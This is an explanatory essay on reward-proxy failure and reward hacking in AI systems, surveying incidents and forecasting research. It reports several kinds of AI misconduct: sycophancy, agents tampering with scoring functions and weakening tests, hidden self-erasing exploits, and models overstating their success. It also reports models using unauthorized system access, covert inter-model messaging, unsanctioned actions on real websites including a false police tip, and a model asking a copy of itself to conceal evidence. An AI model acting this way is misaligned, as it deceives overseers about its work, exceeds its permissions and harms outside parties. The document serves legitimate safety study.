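Nobody can compute a true score for a chatbot that answers millions of people, so companies learn from users, outside evaluators or their own monitoring that a proxy has failed, sometimes only after the model is in wide use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

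OpenAI trains updates to ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was a reasonable proxy, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

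A small change in reward weights can reverse which answer training favours. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user feedback. If feedback has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's combined score is higher by 3w − 1 points. This difference is −0.1 at w = 0.3 and 0.2 at w = 0.4. At optimization strength b = 10, the odds of flattery fall by a factor of 2.7 when w = 0.3 and rise by a factor of 7.4 when w = 0.4. The GPT-4o failure may therefore be mainly due to a change of proxy, with no increase in optimization strength. Training steps or KL divergences for this update and earlier ones would help show whether strength increased, but OpenAI's account doesn't include them.

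Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet no evaluation in the release process measured it. The company gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

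The A/B test was a poor check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that training had just optimized. A higher approval rate showed that the optimization had worked, but OpenAI took it as a sign that the model was better. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy hearing that a rash plan is brilliant but regret it a month later, after the A/B test has ended.

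OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The warning before launch partly supports the reply that people can see the divergence early, but it was a vague impression, and the quantitative results were all favorable. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to block launches on qualitative grounds even when A/B tests look good.

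*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts OpenAI's own explanation of a case that is easier to classify. OpenAI built a reward model to give its AI a "nerdy" persona, and this reward model scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models mentioned them more often, and OpenAI used some of their answers to fine-tune new models, so the habit passed from one version to the next. This is the same kind of error as rewarding length. It was also easier to notice than flattery, because a single flattering answer can look reasonable.

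### Agents that tamper with their scores

Wang and colleagues class sycophancy with long-windedness because in both the model exploits surface features that tend to go with high scores. They class rewriting tests separately because the model then changes the scoring system. The second kind of failure has become common in programming agents.

Much of the evidence comes from METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes. In 2025 it spent 15 days testing early checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI's system card for the two models, METR detected attempted reward hacking by o3 in roughly 1% of all task attempts. But on a task to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs, or 21%. In some runs it replaced the timing functions so that they recorded almost no running time.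 With so few runs, the underlying rate for that task could be from about 7% to 42%, but it is clearly far above 1%. These fakes produced implausibly high scores, which made them easier to spot than more modest fakes would have been.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that the models it studied knew that users didn't want them to cheat and cheated anyway. It also describes a failure that didn't involve cheating, in which an agent's code for a small set of real software tasks often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

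METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers newer agents, including the most capable internal models at four companies. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about these findings, reports cheating in 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks. One agent designed an exploit that would erase itself after running so that file checks wouldn't reveal it.

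That 16% is a share of successes, so it can be high on hard tasks even if agents cheat no more often on them. Suppose an agent cheats successfully in 5% of attempts at any task, and honestly solves 90% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones. Cheating then accounts for 5% of its successes on easy tasks and 17% on hard ones. METR's other observations suggest that difficulty also raises the rate of cheating. Rogero cites METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, which asks agents to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code.

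In June 2026 the problem became large enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

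| Runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The last row gives the estimate an evaluator would get by trusting the test scores, and it is at least 24 times the estimate in the first row. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It also notes that the wording of a task and the agent's other instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the record rate may not be due to capability alone.

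Comparisons between models don't settle whether more capable ones cheat more. Rogero cites a report by the software company Cursor that found they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern, except among Claude models. On SpecBench, more capable models cheated less.

The most serious incident Rogero describes took place inside OpenAI, where models in training exploited an internal software management system for more than two months in 2026, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this when the system crashed in early July, then revoked the access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to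 cheat on their tests. Successful cheating raises the score, so continued training on it would tend to reinforce the cheating.

### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

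In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as claiming to recall "someone matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact fields on the site blank.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses more serious incidents that became known in the summer of 2026, in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' computers during security tests. It attributes them to poor operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It is doubtful whether these incidents are proxy failures. The willingness to take harmful actions could come from a proxy that rewards finished tasks and ignores the effects on everyone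 else, as in the mathematical models where optimization sacrifices whatever the proxy leaves out. To establish this, researchers would have to show that runs in which Claude overstepped its limits earned more reward in training than runs in which it stopped.

Other explanations are possible. A model that invents a police tip may have misjudged which forms it was supposed to submit, and it is hard to see what score the tip would raise. In the computer break-ins, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. The October cases therefore add little evidence for extremal Goodhart, though getting around a fee or a limit to finish a task does at least fit the pattern.

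The break-ins are more informative, at least about how long a failure can go unnoticed:

| Failure | When it began | What led to its discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | User feedback and early monitoring | 3 days |
| OpenAI models' use of an internal system | Spring 2026 | A system crash | Over 2 months |
| First three Claude break-ins | From April 2026 | A search of 141,000 transcripts | Up to 4 months |
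| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Collecting transcripts to share with METR | About 7 months |

The dates of the first three break-ins come from Anthropic's July report, and the fourth appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

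Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is a weak test of the search. If the search had a 25% chance of missing each such incident, it would still find all four about 32% of the time. Claude might also overlook behaviour that Claude models tend to consider acceptable.

### What case evidence cannot show

None of these cases includes a comparison run with the same model, data and proxy but less training. OpenAI changed the reward signals, the data and the use of memory in a single GPT-4o update. GPT-5.6 Sol differs from o3 in its training and capability, and METR changed its tasks between evaluating the two. These cases can show that a high proxy score went with a bad result, but not where the turning point was or whether there was one. Controlled experiments, such as those with Countdown-Code, are much better evidence on that.

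The record also leaves out every failure that nobody noticed. People quickly notice goblins, and a sycophantic model used by a large part of the public produces complaints within days, but a reward model that made answers slightly less accurate on obscure medical questions might never attract attention. A growing number of reported incidents also doesn't show that incidents are becoming more common, because companies that look harder will find more. Anthropic increased the number of transcripts it searched more than 3,000-fold between July and September 2026.

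Within these limits, the harm has mostly been modest and developers have usually corrected it. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update in under a week, and METR caught o3's tampering in checkpoints that predated the final model. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and run the model without its usual cyber safeguards. Ordinary users also encounter cheating. Rogero cites a study by the research organization Transluce in which nearly 2% of real coding transcripts contained severe cases of agents overstating their success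 or weakening the checks on their work.

The GPT-4o case is the clearest evidence against relying on pre-release tests, because the model passed them and the failure still reached the public. The METR cases are more encouraging, since the cheating was crude enough for evaluators to catch. METR takes GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour as a good sign about OpenAI's ability to detect worse problems, partly because OpenAI avoids training against the model's written reasoning. Such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because it might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

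## Can the failure be forecast from weaker optimization?

Many researchers expect warning signs before a serious failure, because developers increase optimization strength in steps and small failures come before large ones. This is the main reply to the distribution-shift argument. The modest version is that a team will notice a decline soon after it starts, and a bolder version is that the team can predict it from results under weaker optimization. Several experiments now test the bolder version directly.

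### The case for gradual and visible failure

The strongest form of the reply is that a proxy that would fail badly under strong optimization will usually fail mildly first, while it is still easy to correct, for two reasons. First, the average goal score changes continuously with optimization strength, and the measured curves for reward models bend smoothly. Second, no developer jumps from a lightly optimized model to an extremely capable one. Each model is somewhat stronger than the last, and people learn from its failures what to fix in the next.

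Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, defends a version of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to Yudkowsky. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. He also thinks training doesn't have to cross a "drastic" shift from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* traces this to a broader expectation that each advance will add a little capability and be widely used before the next one builds on it.

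Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more optimistic. They argue that human values are easy for a model to learn, so a model that steadily became more capable would acquire them before it could do catastrophic damage.

Increasing optimization strength gradually can help even a team that makes no forecast. Goal B in the worked example drops by 20 points when the outcome x exceeds 4. If the team raises the strength b by 0.25 at a time, the average gain is 1.51 at b = 1.75, 1.55 at 2, 1.45 at 2.25 and 1.16 at 2.5. The team can then return to b = 2, having lost little. This works only if the team measures the goal after every step, keeps the steps small, and can undo whatever went wrong at 2.5.

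### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that the steps will stay small. He predicts that some AI system will eventually generalize far beyond its training and master fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that its good behaviour will fail "in the same stroke that its capabilities leap forward". He calls this the "sharp left turn".

Soares argues that capabilities carry over to new domains because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, but that nothing equally strong pulls a system's goals towards what people want. A system trained to accept being shut down may work out that shutdown would stop it from achieving its goals, and that reason to resist would compete with the trained habit. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it made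 them enjoy food and sex because this helped them do so. Their descendants invented contraception, which lets people have sex without reproducing.

If Soares is right, good test results before a sharp left turn are weak evidence. He expects early systems to score better and better on alignment tests and so create "a false sense of security", and he concedes that sceptics may remain unconvinced until it is too late. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to later work by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that the two offer no theory that data could refute. Yudkowsky (2016) had already worried about whether his disagreement with Christiano would be testable "before the mission-critical stage". Soares does name some things that could change his mind, such as a better technical understanding of intelligence, or systems passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn.

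In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that the jump in human capabilities had a special cause. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost when the animal died. Once humans could pass on even a small fraction of it, progress became far faster than biological evolution. AI developers don't throw away learning on that scale, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump.

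Pope accepts that progress could still become very fast if AIs do AI research or gather their own training data, but argues that developers can experiment with both in advance. As evidence that alignment would survive such progress, Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and expects no serious conflict between any technique and any advance. The list is weak evidence about extremal Goodhart, because most of the advances make training cheaper or more stable and don't obviously give a model new ways to raise its score.

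Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but still expects trouble because an AI that keeps forming ideas, checking them and building on them creates its own distribution shift. Each discovery gives it options that nobody tested. Byrnes's *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose* adds that controlling what an AI observes gives only limited control over a system that can work out something important just by thinking. One commenter on Byrnes's *Sharp left turn discourse an opinionated review* replied that people gain experience with each generation of models and need not take any dangerously large leap. Byrnes paraphrased this, in terms he admitted were uncharitable, as the claim that no sharp left turn has happened yet and so none ever will.

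The disagreement is largely about whether new options arrive in small steps. Smooth reward-model curves don't settle this, because the policies tested only wrote single answers, and some simple agents went through phase transitions when their networks grew. Christiano concedes that there is probably no reward function that people would want an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible. He also concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so their failures may not force them to solve it in time.

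### Predicting when reward hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested whether a team can predict before a training run how reward hacking will develop during it. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. If a run never reaches that point, they count its last step as the onset.

In their main setting, models learn to solve 992 programming problems from LeetCode. The instructions say that run_tests() will evaluate the solution but don't show the function, so a model can write its own. A model earns the full reward by passing either the real tests or its own version. The researchers collected 325 runs under 33 training recipes, most of them in this setting. A recipe specifies the starting model, the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem.

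The hacking rate before training did not determine the onset. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach 50% than models that hacked less. The earlier rule for how a habit spreads suggests one reason. Under that rule, the log-odds of hacking grow at a rate equal to the difference in reward between hacking and honest work. Suppose hacking always earns a reward of 1. A model that hacks in 1% of its answers and solves 90% of problems honestly has a difference of 0.1, so it takes 46 units of optimization to reach 50%. One that hacks in 0.1% of its answers but solves 40% of problems honestly has a difference of 0.6, so it takes 11.5 units.

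To predict the onset, Deng and colleagues replace the network with a table. For each problem, it holds the probabilities that the model answers correctly, hacks or does something else. Each simulated training step has three parts:

1. Select the problems that the recipe schedules for this step.
2. Draw answers at random according to the probabilities in the table.
3. Adjust the log-odds of correct answers and hacks on all problems, depending on which answers earned more reward than others to the same problem.

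The researchers use a few real "reference" runs to learn the size of these adjustments, including how much a hack on one problem makes hacks on others more likely.

For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all under one recipe, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes. They filled in the starting table by sampling 1,024 answers per problem from the larger model before training, then simulated 100 runs of each recipe. For comparison, they predicted the onset from five real runs of the same recipe and scored both predictions against five other real runs.

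| | Prediction from five real runs | Prediction from SimHack |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 23.5% | 11.3% |
| Loss when predicting an early onset (20th percentile) | 0.083 | 0.079 |
| Rank correlation with the real order of the recipes | 0.67 | 0.85 |

SimHack's 11.3% average error includes one recipe where both methods had an error of exactly zero, most likely because its runs never reached the onset and the last step counted as the onset for all of them. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, which is still about as small as the test could measure. Two groups of five real runs differed by 23.5% on average, so a prediction midway between them would miss each by about half that.

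Predictions of an unusually early onset matter more for safety, but they were less consistent. SimHack did worse than five real runs on three of the eight recipes. With 32 answers per problem, its loss was 0.144, equivalent to predicting the early onset about 18% too late or 72% too early.

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to select four problem orderings that they had designed to delay hacking, then trained real models on them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four baseline orderings. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because one baseline deliberately put the most hackable problems first. Another put easy problems first, which also led to early hacking, perhaps because correct answers to the hard problems at the end were too rare to compete with hacks.

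Sampling more answers per problem also made hacking start earlier. If a model hacks in one answer out of 1,000, a batch of 16 answers contains a hack 1.6% of the time and a batch of 64 does 6.2% of the time, so the hack turns up sooner in training.

These results show that a team can transfer knowledge of a known failure from a small model to a larger one, but not that it can predict a failure from runs in which nothing went wrong. The simulator learns how hacking spreads from reference runs that contain hacking, on the same problems and with a detector that already recognizes it. A new type of hack might count as "something else".

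Even when the loophole is known, the most common early failure may not be the one that grows. In a second setting, models could earn full reward by passing only the example tests in the instructions. At first, most wrong programs that passed were genuine but faulty attempts to solve the task. Programs that stored the expected outputs were much rarer, but they eventually dominated training.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a warning sign that can appear before a model hacks often. The sign is a high score when the model is probed directly with a fixed set of answers that pass the proxy but fail the true test. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with a high score were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low score reached only 25%. The score therefore adds information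 to the current hacking rate, but computing it requires examples of answers that fool the proxy.

### Predicting rare behaviour from small samples

A behaviour that never appears in 1,000 test queries may still appear among millions of real ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk from queries that have not yet produced the behaviour. They use the fact that such a query may still produce it if repeated often enough. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the probability that a single answer to it shows the behaviour.

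The method has five steps:

1. Collect a set of test queries, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making chlorine gas, and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest scores. For each one, find the share S of all queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + c.
4. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S = 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + c)/a. (The published formula has the sign of the constant reversed.)
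5. Convert the score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line in step 3 comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values approaches one of three shapes. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line, which means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by the same factor.

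In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has p = 0.0001%, and the worst of 1,000 has p = 0.01%. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it keeps doing so:

| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than generating and judging many answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000.

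The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the first figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer could use such a forecast to decide where to test more, but a single low forecast doesn't prove that a model is safe.

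The researchers also tested whether a model given different system prompts would choose answers that involved seeking power, preserving itself or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on questions where no test prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one. These were multiple-choice questions, so the model may behave differently when it acts freely.

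The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. In terms of Arbital's barrels, it predicts what many more draws from barrel A will contain. So it fits best-of-n better than reinforcement learning. Increasing n means more draws from the same policy, while reinforcement learning changes the policy and therefore the probabilities of its outputs.

It also requires someone to name the bad behaviour in advance. The team doesn't know that outcomes above 4 are bad. If it did, it could easily predict how often they would occur under goal B at any optimization strength.

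### Indicators measured during training

A team can watch during training for indicators that the proxy is diverging from the goal, instead of making one forecast beforehand. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tried two such indicators while training an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length.

The first indicator is the rolling correlation between the proxy score and the true reward over recent answers. The second, the Regret Gap, is

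(rise in proxy score) − α × (rise in true reward).

The constant α converts true reward into units of proxy score. Sahoo and Shenk estimate it from the first tenth of training, when they assume the two still move together.

The model learned to write until it hit its 256-token limit, which often left no room for the required answer at the end. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. The rolling correlation stayed near zero for the whole run and ended at −0.02. The Regret Gap rose unevenly from zero to nearly 2 and ended at 1.1.

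The correlation was low from the start, so it correctly indicated a bad proxy but not when the model would stop answering. The Regret Gap did rise during training. But if the true reward barely moves in the first tenth of a run, noise largely determines α.

The failure barely showed in the true reward, which was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model got 50% of the questions right and 40% wrong and left 10% unanswered, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards it got 7% right and 4% wrong and left 89% unanswered, for an average of about 0.03. An indicator can't be more reliable than the measure of the goal it relies on, and both indicators here relied on this reward, which scored silence above a wrong answer.

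In principle, the relation between the two scores can give a warning before the goal score falls. By the covariance rule, the slope of the goal score equals the covariance of the goal and proxy scores across the current policy's outputs. The table gives this slope for the two invented goals, including goal A (x − x²/8).

| Strength b | Slope for goal A | Slope for goal B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
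| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.08 |

Goal A's slope falls steadily, which clearly points to a turn at b = 4. Goal B's slope is higher than goal A's at b = 1 but reaches zero just before b = 2. Even the small drop to 0.91 would be hard to detect, because it comes entirely from failures that occur once in 740 outcomes.

Estimating this covariance requires a trusted way to score how well the current policy's outputs meet the goal. Outputs can be scored against correct answers in mathematics or law exams, and by a gold reward model in an experiment. For open-ended advice, a developer would have to pay people to judge samples throughout training, and their judgement may get worse as the outputs become more persuasive or harder to check.

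### When early warning works

A forecast from weaker optimization is reliable if four conditions hold. Goals A and B differ on two of them:

| Condition | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| The error already shows at the strengths tested | Yes, the average gap doubles from b = 0 to b = 1 | Barely, in 1 outcome out of 740 at b = 1 |
| People can measure the goal on optimized outputs | Yes, by assumption | Yes, by assumption |
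| The same formula holds beyond the tested range | Yes | No |
| No new strategy becomes attainable | Yes | Yes |

The difference greatly affects forecasts. A parabola through the exact gains at b = 0, 0.5 and 1 gives the correct turning point for goal A. For goal B, the same method puts the turning point at about b = 14 and predicts a gain of 7 there. The real turning point is just below b = 2, and at b = 14 the policy is 6 points worse than the base policy.

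Measurement error can make the forecast inaccurate even for goal A. If the measured gain at b = 0.5 is off by 0.02, the predicted turning point moves from 4 to either 2.6 or 10, depending on the direction of the error. An average over 2,000 judged outputs has a standard error of about 0.02. The team can reduce this error by measuring the gap between proxy and goal on each output, because the gap varies much less across outputs. The same 2,000 outputs then give a standard error of about 0.005, which would put the turning point between 3.5 and 4.7.

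For reward models, the third condition has some support, since Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula held when they went from 1,000 answers to 60,000. But a formula that holds over one range may still fail over the next, so a team that relies on it should keep checking it as optimization increases.

A team can also look for the error among the outputs with the highest proxy scores, where it is most likely to be. Finding a failure of goal B by judging random outputs from the base policy takes about 95,000 judgements. But calculating proxy scores takes little compute, so the team can generate 100,000 outputs and judge only the one with the highest score. There is a 96% chance that this output scores above 4 and reveals the problem. This method tests the proxy under much stronger selection than the team plans to use. Jones and colleagues warn that deliberate searches for bad behaviour can find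 cases too rare to matter, and can miss others if they are aimed at the wrong place.

Such a search can't find a strategy that is unavailable to the model during testing, such as administering drugs in Arbital's example of a smile-making AI. Testers would have to give the model realistic versions of its future options, and the evidence would be weaker if the model could recognize the tests.
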